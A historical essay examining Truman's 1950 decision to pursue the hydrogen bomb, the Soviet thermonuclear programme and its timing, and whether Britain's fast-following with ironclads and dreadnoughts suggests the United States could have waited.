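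American cities were better targets for a hydrogen bomb than Soviet ones. DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, pointed out that the Soviet Union had far fewer important ports, so delivery by ship would favour the Soviets. McMahon himself agreed that "ours are the cities most threatened by the super", and warned that a hydrogen bomb carried into New York harbour on an ordinary-looking merchant ship could destroy the entire city.

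He nevertheless reached the opposite conclusion to the bomb's opponents. Because the bomb would help the Soviet Union so much, he thought, the Soviets were bound to want it, and America had to get it first. His case depended on a Soviet bomb being inevitable, since otherwise the loss to the American stockpile could be avoided. It also depended on deterrence, because an American hydrogen bomb could not stop a ship from entering New York harbour.

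Making a hydrogen bomb would also use up reactor neutrons that could make material for fission bombs. Uranium that absorbs neutrons becomes plutonium for fission bombs, while lithium that absorbs them produces tritium for hydrogen bombs. Each neutron can make at most one atom of either, and a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom, so making a gram of tritium uses neutrons that could have made about 80 grams of plutonium. The Commission had asked the GAC about this conflict, including whether a hydrogen bomb would be worth two, five or fifty existing weapons.

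In December, DuBridge compared the cost of destroying a given area with hydrogen bombs and with fission bombs. The material in one hydrogen bomb's fission trigger could make four fission bombs, and the reactor time needed for its tritium could produce four more. A hydrogen bomb with a thousand times the energy of a fission bomb would destroy only about a hundred times the area, because much of the energy would go into overkill near the centre. DuBridge thought that 30 fission bombs could match it against any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that destroying a given area with a hydrogen bomb would cost a half to a third as much.

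Even DuBridge, who opposed the bomb, expected it to be cheaper. The full GAC had been unsure about this in October. The Joint Chiefs, who favoured the bomb, expected it to use ore and factories more efficiently for very large explosions. But the saving was modest for a weapon that nobody could yet design, and it would have mattered only if America needed to destroy much more than it already could.

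McMahon disputed that the country would lose any plutonium, arguing that it would not build the half-dozen extra reactors quickly without a hydrogen bomb programme. That was a reasonable political prediction. The GAC, however, had already recommended that, even without the hydrogen bomb, the country promptly start a project to produce neutrons and study what further production plants would cost and yield. The country therefore at least had the option of using more reactors to enlarge its existing lead.

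Participants in the debate therefore examined the write-off premise only partially. The commissioners compared the damage America could do with and without the new weapon, and DuBridge worked out how many fission bombs America would have to give up to build it. Smyth said he had considered the military position over the next five or ten years with both countries developing the bomb. He doubted that it would give America an advantage even if the Soviets built one, but he did not explain why. None of the bomb's supporters compared a world where both countries had it with one where neither did.

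### Truman's decision

The debate became public by accident when a senator mentioned the bomb on television, and the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November. In response, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak about the bomb. He had also appointed the special committee of Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, in which Acheson had the deciding vote.

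Lilienthal's objections were broader than the GAC's technical doubts. He told Truman in November that the bomb would not add to the country's overall strength and might reduce it. He argued that fission bombs were already a deterrent, and that the extra damage hydrogen bombs could do to Russia was not significant. Building a weapon with almost unlimited power and no peaceful use would lead much of the world to think that America had given up on peace. He also thought Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems, and that the new bomb would increase that reliance.

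Acheson listened to both sides. He spoke to Oppenheimer, a friend from their earlier work on international control, but found his argument unconvincing. Within the State Department, George Kennan opposed the bomb and Paul Nitze, who was succeeding Kennan as head of policy planning, supported it. Galison and Bernstein note that critics were already blaming Acheson for the Communist victory in China, and that he may not have wanted another charge of weakness.

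The committee first met on 22 December. Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other, and it did not meet again for more than a month. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs' paper of 13 January reached Truman, who thought it "made a lot of sense". The Chiefs estimated the cost of developing one weapon to test whether it would work at $100 million to $200 million. They denied that they intended to destroy large cities for their own sake, and said it was folly to argue about whether one weapon was more immoral than another. By late January Smyth was hinting that he might now support the bomb, and Pike said he did not know what his own views were.

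The committee met for the second and last time on 31 January. Acheson wanted the report to recommend explicitly that Truman put off any decision about producing hydrogen bombs, but dropped the passage when Johnson objected. Lilienthal reluctantly joined the other two in recommending that the country proceed, at least as far as a test. Johnson said that Congress was pressing for a decision and that every hour counted. He already had an appointment with Truman at 12:30, so the three men took the report there, and Truman approved it in seven minutes.

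The decision was less sudden than the brief meeting might suggest, because Truman had been moving towards it for weeks. But the meeting left no time to re-examine the premises. Lilienthal did get one change to the public announcement, which now said that the Commission would "continue" its work. This wording made clear that the Commission was not starting from nothing, and may have protected it from accusations of neglect.

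Truman privately ordered Lilienthal to find out whether the weapon was feasible. According to Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Truman also directed that work on the bomb's other military components and on the means of carrying it proceed at the same time. He neither ordered nor ruled out producing a stockpile. He also told Lilienthal to release no more official information without presidential approval.

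The House of Representatives cheered the announcement. In a poll taken around that time, 73 per cent of respondents supported developing the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, although about half wanted the government to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

On the same day, Truman ordered a review of American aims and strategy in light of the Soviet fission bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. The recommendation for this review, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether a programme to test the hydrogen bomb's feasibility would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" that might follow. The reviewers finished in April 1950, more than two months after Truman approved the work.

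## Whether the Soviet Union would have built the hydrogen bomb anyway

Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb for three and a half years when Truman announced the American programme. Supporters of the American programme were right that the Soviets would try to build one, although they had little evidence at the time. But they should have paid more attention to how the Soviets would respond, because American work had helped start the Soviet project and later made it more urgent.

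Much of the evidence comes from German Goncharov, who had worked at the Soviet weapons laboratory in Sarov since the 1950s. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Goncharov used papers from the Russian Presidential Archive, which is closed to foreign scholars. Outsiders therefore can't easily check his account, but it relies largely on dated government orders and technical reports, which are usually better evidence than recollections.

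### Soviet work before Truman's announcement

The physicist Yakov Frenkel made the first known Soviet proposal for a hydrogen bomb on 22 September 1945, when he suggested using the heat of a fission bomb to fuse light nuclei. He sent the idea to Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet nuclear programme. Goncharov explains in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that Kurchatov already had spies' reports of American work on the same idea.

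Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, had a Soviet physicist question Niels Bohr about the "superbomb" that November, after Bohr returned to Denmark from the United States. Bohr said he thought a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". His answer didn't convince the directors of the Soviet project to dismiss the spies' reports, but it strengthened their view that they should concentrate on the fission bomb. In June 1946 a small group under Yakov Zel'dovich began theoretical work on fusion.

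The project became official after Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the American "Super" on 13 March 1948. A translation reached Stalin in April. On 10 June the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, ordered the weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. It also gave a physics institute in Moscow 48 hours to set up a theoretical group under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov.

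Tamm's group did not have access to the spies' papers. Within a few months Sakharov thought of a design quite different from the one Fuchs had described. Beria received an official report on it in April 1949, and the weapons laboratory reviewed progress in June, with Sakharov present. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on this design in August 1953.

Fuchs's papers led Soviet leaders to think that the United States might be making major advances on the hydrogen bomb, but the Americans were barely working on it. The Soviet project grew while the United States was doing roughly what the GAC later recommended, although without announcing it. This is the best evidence that the Soviet Union would have built the bomb anyway.

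But Holloway concludes that intelligence about American research first triggered Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb. By 1950 Truman could not undo that, and could only choose whether to give the Soviets more reasons to hurry.

### Soviet decisions after January 1950

The committee in charge of Soviet nuclear work met to discuss the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's announcement, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. On 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered a one-megaton bomb. It wanted a smaller model tested in June 1952 and the full weapon by 1954. The council also ordered tritium production, and Sakharov moved to the weapons laboratory in March.

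Truman's announcement probably brought these orders forward, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. The design was already more than a year old, and the successful fission test of August 1949 had allowed the laboratory to turn to its next weapon. A programme this detailed would also have been hard to draw up from nothing in four weeks. If Truman had decided against the hydrogen bomb, a delay of some months seems more likely than no Soviet programme at all.

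The laboratory had its own reasons for wanting the hydrogen bomb. In July 1950 its scientific council considered a fission bomb as an alternative. This bomb would have had the force of several hundred thousand tons of TNT and looked fully competitive with the planned hydrogen bomb. The council decided that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, because the hydrogen bomb might eventually release almost unlimited energy.

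*Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018) recounts that Acheson supported the American programme partly because he believed that the Soviet Union would not delay its own whatever the United States did. The Soviet documents support that belief, but they don't show that American actions made no difference. Holloway finds that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 all made the Soviet effort more urgent.

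The Soviet government pressed its scientists harder after the first American hydrogen test, but they still finished behind schedule. In December 1951 the government had postponed the test of its first model from June 1952 to March 1953. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, and a month later Beria told the Soviet scientists "to marshal every effort" to finish theirs. They tested it in August 1953, five months later than planned. Beria's order may have prevented a longer delay.

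### Sakharov's view of American restraint

Sakharov thought American restraint would have been useless. *Andrei Sakharov* (2014), an online biography, quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have taken any American renunciation of the bomb, temporary or permanent, "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity". He thought Stalin would have carried on in either case, out of suspicion or to take advantage of the mistake. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that he also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal for an agreement not to build the weapon.

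Sakharov's memoirs are the main source for these opinions. He wrote them between 1980 and 1986, more than 30 years after the events, while he was in internal exile for political dissent. He still honoured his promise to protect state secrets, so he described the bomb designs only in very general terms, as Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* points out.

At least one story in the memoirs also fits poorly with the records. Sakharov described proposing a giant nuclear torpedo and then feeling ashamed when an admiral was disgusted by it. According to AIP's *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, the idea was not his, and Stalin had endorsed it in 1952. The article presents the story as better evidence of his conscience than of what happened.

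*The Metamorphosis of Andrei Sakharov* (Gorelik, 2002) describes how Sakharov twice turned down invitations to join the nuclear project but later recalled a "true war psychology" among the designers. A memoir is good evidence of what its author saw and felt, so this recollection suggests that the scientists would not have slowed down by themselves. Sakharov's opinion about Stalin is weaker evidence, because he was a junior physicist in 1949 with no part in decisions at the top, and he was judging how other people would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

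Still, he had no obvious reason to defend the American decision. He strongly disagreed with Teller about testing bombs in the atmosphere and missile defence, but thought American academics had treated Teller unfairly over the hydrogen bomb.

The documents also fit much of what Sakharov wrote. Stalin's government took up the hydrogen bomb in 1948, when the Americans were doing almost no work on it, and Bohr's denial did not end its interest. But the denial helped keep the Soviet project focused on fission bombs, so Soviet leaders heeded at least one sign that the weapon might be unimportant. Sakharov's argument also barely covers the period after Stalin died in March 1953 and others took over.

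### Four tests

The table compares the four tests that matter most for measuring the American lead.

| Date | Country | Force (megatons) | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | About 10 | An 80-ton experimental device, too big to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 | A bomb that an aircraft could carry, of a type with limited power |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 | A device that could readily become an aircraft bomb |
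| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 | A bomb dropped from an aircraft, deliberately set to about half power |

The first Soviet test came less than ten months after the first American one. Defenders of Truman's decision used this short gap to argue that he had acted just in time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replied that the real gap was three years, because the Soviet Union did not test a comparable weapon until November 1955.

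The three-year figure is the better measure of the technical lead. The American device of 1952 used one nuclear explosion to set off a second, separate stage, and designers could make bombs of this kind almost as powerful as they liked. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had only one stage. Its designers hoped to raise its yield to several megatons, but by mid-1954 they knew that a bomb of that size would be difficult to push beyond 0.5 to 1 megaton without a lot of expensive material.

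The limit on the Soviet bomb's power and its heavy weight are good reasons to treat it as a lesser weapon. For each ton it weighed, it released about a tenth as much energy as the first American hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. American scientists described it as an enhanced fission bomb, partly because about 80 per cent of its energy came from fission. That is a poor test, because the American device had the same proportion, as *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out.

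Americans also had political reasons to argue about whether the device the Soviets tested in 1953 was a true hydrogen bomb. If it was, Oppenheimer and others appeared to have held the United States back. If it wasn't, his earlier doubts seemed more reasonable.

In August 1953 the Soviet Union had a bomb it could drop, while the United States had only an enormous experimental hydrogen device. In that respect the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead, but the United States already had a fission bomb of similar power, which it had tested at several hundred kilotons in 1952. By 1954 Los Alamos had designed and produced four types of deliverable hydrogen bomb under an emergency programme, and one entered the stockpile untested.

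The distinction would have made less difference to the damage in a city under attack. The Soviet bomb was about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki and, by DuBridge's rule for converting energy into area destroyed, would have devastated about seven times the area.

### The design that did not work

The hydrogen bomb design that Americans debated in 1949 proved unworkable. A fission bomb was supposed to ignite part of the deuterium fuel, and fusion would then spread through the rest. Within months of Truman's decision, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues at Los Alamos calculated that starting the reaction would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Even if the reaction started, the fuel would probably lose heat too fast for it to continue.

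Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a 1952 history that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". Hirsch and Mathews obtained the history from the US government and interviewed Bethe about the calculations that revealed the errors. He told them that the scientists could have done these calculations earlier, because the necessary data were already available (*The H-Bomb*, 1990). Truman could therefore have known that the existing design was unlikely to work before he made his decision.

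In early 1951 Ulam suggested using a fission bomb to compress separate fusion fuel instead of just heating it. Teller found a better way to do this, and the November 1952 test proved the idea worked. Bethe thought the discovery had depended on a series of accidents and that a Soviet team was unlikely to have followed the same path. Teller disagreed, arguing that someone improving the old design might well have arrived at the new one.

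The Soviets also spent years on the failed design, which they had learned about from Fuchs and did not abandon until the beginning of 1954. Fuchs had also given them an early version of an idea that later proved crucial, but they treated it as a backup and did not analyse it. The Americans had similarly failed to see its importance before 1951. Fuchs's spying encouraged the Soviet government to start a project and then led some of its best physicists in the wrong direction.

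The American head start was therefore partly luck. The larger American programme also helped, because Teller's contribution built on the design of a test that it was already preparing. Without the breakthrough, the United States would have had no head start but would still have given the Soviets a reason to work harder.

### Whether American tests gave away the secret

Hirsch and Mathews argued that the United States may have given the Soviets the crucial idea by exploding its device in the open air. The explosion scattered radioactive debris around the world, and a competent scientist who collected enough of it could have worked out from the mixture of elements that the fuel had been strongly compressed.

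Bethe said that the Soviets had probably learned from the debris of the American test, but added, "I can't prove it". He thought they would have needed about three years to study the debris and build their own bomb. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also thought the debris might have helped, and that without the American test the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, a leading government science adviser, had worried before the test that the Soviets would learn from it.

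British scientists told Bethe in 1960 that they had discovered the same principle in this way, by analysing debris that the Americans had given them from the Soviet test of 1955. But Hirsch and Mathews acknowledged that they did not know whether the Soviets had used American test debris. Their article received mixed reviews, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*.

Russian weapons designers denied learning anything of interest from the 1952 American test. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) published their own history, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, in a Russian physics journal that had earlier translated the article by Hirsch and Mathews. Holloway reports that Goncharov's evidence also shows that the designers learned nothing of interest from the test.

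Goncharov's dates are more persuasive than the denials. In November 1953, a year after the American test, the Soviet government ordered a more powerful version of its single-stage bomb. Sakharov later admitted that he had pushed this proposal, which came to nothing. In January 1954 he and Zel'dovich sketched a two-stage bomb, but their paper still lacked the crucial step. If the debris had revealed the secret, they should have been closer to it 14 months after the test.

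Soviet scientists found a workable design in March and April 1954, just after the second American test. By Goncharov's account, news of such a powerful explosion convinced them that an effective method existed and that it could not be either of the approaches they had been trying, which left only a two-stage design.

Goncharov and the other designers had a reason to play down foreign help. Holloway describes a bitter Russian dispute over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit for Soviet nuclear weapons. But Goncharov credits espionage with a large part in starting the programme, which makes the denial about the debris easier to believe.

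Wellerstein and Geist offer another explanation for the rapid Soviet progress. They argue that working on the single-stage bomb prepared Soviet designers for the two-stage one, so the single-stage design was less of a dead end than Americans supposed. The earliest Soviet sketch of a two-stage bomb used that design as its second stage.

The debris from 1952 therefore probably did not reveal the secret, but the American tests still helped the Soviets by showing that a much more powerful bomb was possible. The no-provocation premise fails here even if nobody in the Soviet Union ever analysed the debris. It is harder to say how much time the tests saved. Some Soviet designers had been urging work on a two-stage bomb since 1952, before the first American test, so they might have found the method anyway, but it might have taken them several more years.

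### How much the American lead was worth

The United States tested a two-stage device three years before the Soviet Union did, but its lead in weapons that aircraft could carry was about 21 months, from the American test of March 1954 to the Soviet test of November 1955. Britain had the only dreadnoughts in Europe for longer, nearly three years.

American officials did not know they were ahead. In 1952 Foster, the acting secretary of defense, wrote that the United States had to assume the Soviets might have made as much progress as the Americans had. He wanted to expand the programme and warned of disaster if the Soviet Union were first to have about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs. In fact the Soviets had already postponed their first test until 1953 and were still working on the design the Americans had discarded.

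The same year, RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, also concluded that the Soviets might be level or even ahead. It cited some intelligence that was hard to explain otherwise, but admitted there was little sign of the necessary industrial effort. Holloway states that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before August 1953, so RAND was probably reading too much into uncertain reports. Two and a half years of American work had not reduced the fear of being second, because the Americans still did not know what the Soviets were doing.

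The next table shows how many nuclear weapons of all kinds each country had. The American figures are the Department of Energy's official count, and the Soviet ones are the estimates that CNDP reprints.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 |

The American lead grew from about 300 weapons to about 17,000, yet American cities became much less safe. In 1950 five Soviet fission bombs could have done terrible damage but not destroyed the country's ability to fight. RAND estimated that 50 Soviet hydrogen bombs would at least stop American industry from mobilising for war for several years, and at worst leave the United States unable to carry on a war at all. More bombs than that would have given the Americans little further advantage, because the extra bombs could hardly have done more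 damage to the Soviet Union.

This is an example of saturation. RAND expected losses in a large war to depend on how many targets each side left exposed, not on how many weapons each side had. If 50 bombs get through and each destroys a city, the victim loses 50 cities whether it has 500 bombs or 5,000.

RAND also showed that the hydrogen bomb would help a less skilled attacker more than a skilled one. It calculated the chance that a single bomb would destroy a sturdy target such as a steel plant. For an air force that bombed accurately, replacing a 150-kiloton fission bomb with a five-megaton hydrogen bomb roughly tripled the chance, from 30 per cent to near certainty. For one that bombed inaccurately, the chance rose tenfold, from 5 per cent to 50. The United States had more experience of long-range bombing, so the hydrogen bomb reduced the value of that advantage as well as the value of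 its larger stockpile.

RAND therefore had "no doubt" that the relative American position would worsen if both countries had the hydrogen bomb. For the United States the weapon was mainly insurance, since its fission bombs could already do what its war plans required. RAND nevertheless recommended developing the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. Like McMahon in 1949, it assumed that the Soviets could have the weapon sooner or later, and the recommendation made sense given that assumption.

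The American position was still strong in many ways throughout the 1950s. The United States had 12 times as many weapons as the Soviet Union in both 1955 and 1960. It had bases close to Soviet territory, while the Soviets had none near the United States and would have found it hard to deliver their bombs. RAND thought the American advantages in numbers and delivery might be permanent. The larger American force could also have destroyed some Soviet bombers before they took off, and a Soviet leader considering an attack had to expect a much heavier one in return.

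These are good reasons to think that the United States could still deter an attack and bargain from strength, but they don't show that its cities were safe. RAND thought that air defences were well worth having but not fully reliable, especially in a surprise attack. Even if the Americans had stopped three-quarters of the Soviet Union's 200 weapons in 1955, 50 would have got through, though most of those would probably not have been hydrogen bombs.

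If neither country had built a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union could probably still have threatened most large American cities by about 1960, a few years later than it actually did. At McMahon's rate of 23 fission bombs to one of the smaller hydrogen bombs, RAND's 50 hydrogen bombs would have been equivalent to about 1,150 fission bombs of the 1949 kind. The Soviet Union had more weapons than that by 1960. In 1953 it had also finished developing a fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, though it never tested it, and far fewer of those would have been enough.

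## Waiting, following or agreeing to stop instead of going first

Instead of undercutting its own lead, a leader can let a rival introduce the new weapon and then overtake that rival, a policy known as fast following. It can also continue research without deciding to build the weapon, or propose that both sides stop. If any of these would have worked, a leader can recover from being second, and the case for going first is weaker. Britain had practised fast following for decades before Dreadnought, and American officials debated the other two options for the hydrogen bomb between 1949 and 1954.

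### Britain as a follower

In 1804 Robert Fulton, an American inventor who had already offered a submarine to France, came to London to sell his underwater weapons to the British government. William Pitt, the prime minister, encouraged him. By Fulton's account, Lord St Vincent, an admiral who had recently run the Admiralty, called Pitt "the greatest fool that ever existed" for this. St Vincent thought that Britain had no use for such weapons because it already commanded the sea, and that it would lose that command if they worked.

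Fulton is the only witness to this remark, and the British had rejected his weapons by the time he published it. St Vincent's objection leaves open what Britain should have done if another country had taken up the idea. Fulton went home and in 1814 built the first steam warship, to defend New York against the British fleet. The war ended before the ship's first trial, according to *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011).

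In 1858 Sir Baldwin Walker, who was in charge of designing and building the Royal Navy's ships, advised the Admiralty that a country with so large a navy should not make any important change that required a costly new class of ship until a foreign power forced it to. Once that happened, he argued, Britain had to respond immediately. He thought the time had come, because France was building armoured frigates. The government kept his letters confidential, and Hansard for 17 March 1859 records a minister refusing to publish them.

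Gloire, a wooden steam frigate covered in iron plates, prompted this advice. According to Sondhaus's *Ironclad Revolution*, her designer finished the plans in November 1857, and the French laid her down at Toulon in March 1858. Claremont, a British military attaché, visited the yard that year and described the ship to London. He had also watched the French fire heavy guns at iron plates from 20 metres. The best shot split the plates but did not go through them.

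Walker had at first played down what he called the French "experiment". He expected armoured ships to be unstable in heavy seas and thought better guns would soon defeat the armour. A navy with hundreds of wooden ships had an obvious reason to hope he was right. One weakness of fast following is that the leader may be slow to believe that a new weapon works.

Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Britain deliberately let France build the first seagoing ironclad, Gloire, because Britain had a much larger shipbuilding industry and could expect to outbuild France if necessary. (He is not the Nicholas Lambert who wrote about Fisher.) By March 1858 the Admiralty had its own design for an armoured frigate, but it did not want to start a race. In May 1859 it ordered its first seagoing ironclad, HMS Warrior, which had an iron hull and was faster than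 Gloire.

Britain took as long as France to build its first ironclad, 29 months from order to completion. France completed Gloire in August 1860 and Britain completed Warrior in October 1861, so France had a finished seagoing ironclad 14 months before Britain did.

Britain's advantage appeared in the ships that followed. In February 1861 the naval attaché in Paris confirmed that France had ordered ten more ironclads. The admirals on the Board of Admiralty warned that the French might command the Channel by spring 1862, and wanted to build ten new iron ships and convert ten old wooden ones. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, waited three months for more tests of guns and armour. He then had five half-built wooden battleships finished as ironclads, and ordered more iron ships later that year. One of the converted ships, Royal Oak, was ready in 1863, two years before the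 first of the French ships it was meant to match.

According to Andrew Lambert, Britain had regained undisputed superiority by 1864. Waiting had also improved its ships. British armour was at least 25 per cent stronger than French armour, and new British guns could penetrate any French ironclad. In 1861 William Gladstone, the finance minister, had doubted that the French would be ready in less than four years. France finished its ten ships between 1865 and 1867, so his estimate was much closer than the admirals'.

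The policy still had disadvantages. In 1859 naval weakness limited what Britain could do about the war in Italy, and in 1860 the French ambassador threatened to destroy British dockyards if Britain did not support France in a dispute over the Balkans. The government borrowed money to fortify the dockyards. It also ordered two cheaper ironclads, Defence and Resistance, which were slower and less well protected than Gloire and were not useful for long.

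Britain was also lucky in its opponent. Napoleon III, the French emperor, wanted to pressure Britain into supporting his plans for Europe, so he let the British see his ships. British officials obtained detailed drawings. If he had been planning a surprise attack, he would have hidden the ships, and Britain might not have had three months to think.

The new ships also needed the things that Britain had most of, such as ironworks and engine builders. In the 1820s, Henri-Joseph Paixhans, a French artillery officer, had proposed small armoured steamships firing explosive shells, which he hoped would instead make Britain's large supply of experienced sailors matter less. He expected Britain to copy the ships, but thought France would still gain because they needed few such sailors. Breemer points out that Paixhans was wrong, because navies needed experienced crews even more after the age of sail.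 But his reasoning was sound, since a leader can safely follow only if its advantages still matter for the new weapon.

### Lloyd George's argument about Dreadnought

In late July 1908 David Lloyd George, who had become finance minister that spring, told a peace meeting in London that Britain should have waited for another country to build the first dreadnought. He argued that Britain already had overwhelming superiority at sea and had started the new competition itself. "We did not require them. Nobody else was building them," he said of dreadnoughts, according to the United Press Association's *Universal Peace Conference*. If another country had started, he said, Britain's larger shipbuilding industry could have built them faster.

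Lloyd George wanted to spend less on the navy. In a speech reported in Press Association's *Universal Peace*, he compared Britain's two-power standard with the position of Germany, whose army was its only defence against invasion and had no such margin. He then had to write to *The Times* to deny that he had attacked the standard, to which his own government was committed.

He was wrong that nobody else was building such ships, since Japan had already laid down Satsuma and Congress had authorised two American ones. But none of them entered service before 1910, so the mistake barely weakens his argument. It is harder to tell whether Britain could have built faster. The table gives the time from laying the keel to entering service.

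| Ship | Country | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Britain | 14 |
| Bellerophon, the next British dreadnought | Britain | 26 |
| Invincible | Britain | 35 |
| First German dreadnought | Germany | 27 |
| Michigan | United States | 37 |
| Satsuma | Japan | 58 |

Apart from Dreadnought, the British ships were not much quicker to build than the first German one. Later German ships took 36 to 40 months, which gave Britain a clearer advantage, but nobody could have counted on that in 1905.

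Lloyd George's case therefore depends mainly on how many ships Britain could build at once. In 1908 the Admiralty estimated that Germany had the greater capacity, which counted against him, but it greatly overstated what German yards could finish. In 1909 Britain ordered eight ships, not counting the two that New Zealand and Australia paid for, while Germany ordered four. Germany might have ordered more if it had been willing to pay, but Britain clearly had the capacity to outbuild the programme Germany adopted.

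The best reply to Lloyd George is that if Britain had waited, it could not have relied on finding a spare set of heavy guns and mountings when it needed one, let alone enough for several ships. A battleship's heavy guns sat on revolving mountings that took longer to make than the hull, and years to develop. In 1905 only two British firms, Armstrong's and Vickers, made them. Portsmouth finished Dreadnought in 14 months partly by taking guns and mountings that the navy had ordered for the Lord Nelson class.

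Designing a ship also took time. Fisher's committee settled Dreadnought's design in about two months, but the Admiralty had been sketching such ships since 1902, and the committee used an existing type of gun. If Britain had neglected this work, it might have needed a year or more before it could lay a keel.

Despite these objections, Britain could still have waited, though at greater expense. Suppose it had kept a design up to date and waited for Germany to lay a keel. Building at Bellerophon's pace, Britain would have had to start its own ship within about a month to finish at the same time as the Germans. With the mountings already in stock, it could have built the ship in 14 months, which would have left about 13 months to decide. Ordering some mountings early would have cost much less than ordering whole battleships, and they would not have been wasted, since any battleship Britain built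 would need heavy guns.

Sandhaus writes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new battleship eliminated Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. "Eliminated" is too strong, because at the end of 1908 Britain had three of the new ships and Germany had none. But Lloyd George was right that Britain had not needed to reopen a competition it was winning, provided it had prepared properly to follow another country's lead.

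### Research without a commitment to build

The United States could not have copied this policy exactly in 1950, because nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb and there was no finished design to keep ready. But it could have continued its research and improved its fission bombs while it waited to see what the Soviet Union did.

In a 1975 article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the former Livermore director Herbert York worked out what might have happened if the United States had held back. In both of his main cases, the United States gives up the hydrogen bomb but follows the rest of the General Advisory Committee's advice and works hard on fission bombs, including boosted ones. American restraint does not change Soviet policy in either case, and the Soviet Union still tests its first bomb with fusion fuel in August 1953.

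The table sets York's dates beside the actual ones. The "full" hydrogen bomb is the two-stage kind.

| Event | Actual date | York's most probable case | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| First Soviet test using fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American full hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
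| First Soviet full hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York's argument relies on the large fission bomb, which Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb and which became a backup. It was probably more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953, so York thought the Soviet test would only have brought the Soviet Union level with the United States in the damage one bomb could do.

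York thought the Americans would have detected that test and responded with a huge programme, which would have had broader support than the real one had in 1950. At the pace they actually managed after Truman's decision, they would have tested a full hydrogen bomb by April 1956. He thought they might have done it by September 1955, because they would have had better computers, more theoretical work behind them and results from the booster test.

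In York's worst case, the Americans would have finished between two months before the Soviet Union and five months after it. He did not think such a gap mattered, because it usually took several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories. In his most probable case, the Americans would still have been first, because the Soviets would not have had an American test in 1952 to spur them on.

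York also saw a chance, which he put at much less than even, of a much better result. Without an American programme, the discovery might have come late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, to agree not to exploit it. He thought the benefit would have justified some risk.

One objection comes from York's own account of the American discovery. Teller and Ulam found the two-stage design while Los Alamos was finishing its calculations for a 1951 experiment called George. The laboratory had planned George in response to the Soviet fission bomb, to show that fusion could work at all. Teller said that without such a test nobody would have had the confidence to go further. A government that had renounced the hydrogen bomb might well have cancelled George. The booster test would have taught the designers something, but York could not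 be sure that they would have had the same idea as soon, especially if Bethe was right that the discovery had depended on a series of accidents.

York's policy was also easier to reverse than the unconditional renunciation that most GAC members had recommended. York assumed that theorists would keep working on the hydrogen bomb and that the government would change course as soon as the Soviets tested something. It might have been difficult to keep good physicists working on a weapon that the president had promised never to build.

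The warning in August 1953 was also partly luck. It came 27 months before the full Soviet hydrogen bomb because the Soviets tested a more limited design first. If they had gone straight to the two-stage bomb, the United States might have learned of the programme only after it had succeeded. On York's timetable, the Americans would then have been two or three years behind.

Letting the Soviets go first also carried a political risk. In 1949 Bradley and Dean had worried about what allies and the public would think if only the Soviets had the hydrogen bomb. If the United States had held back, Soviet leaders could have announced a hydrogen bomb in August 1953 while the Americans had none of any kind. American officials could have replied that a 500-kiloton fission bomb was just as powerful, but that probably would not have reassured many people.

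The fission bomb also could not fully replace a hydrogen bomb. By DuBridge's rule for converting energy into area, it would have destroyed about a seventh as much area as the first American hydrogen device, and a little under half as much as the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1955. The United States could have made up the difference by using more bombs, though each needed a lot of uranium or plutonium.

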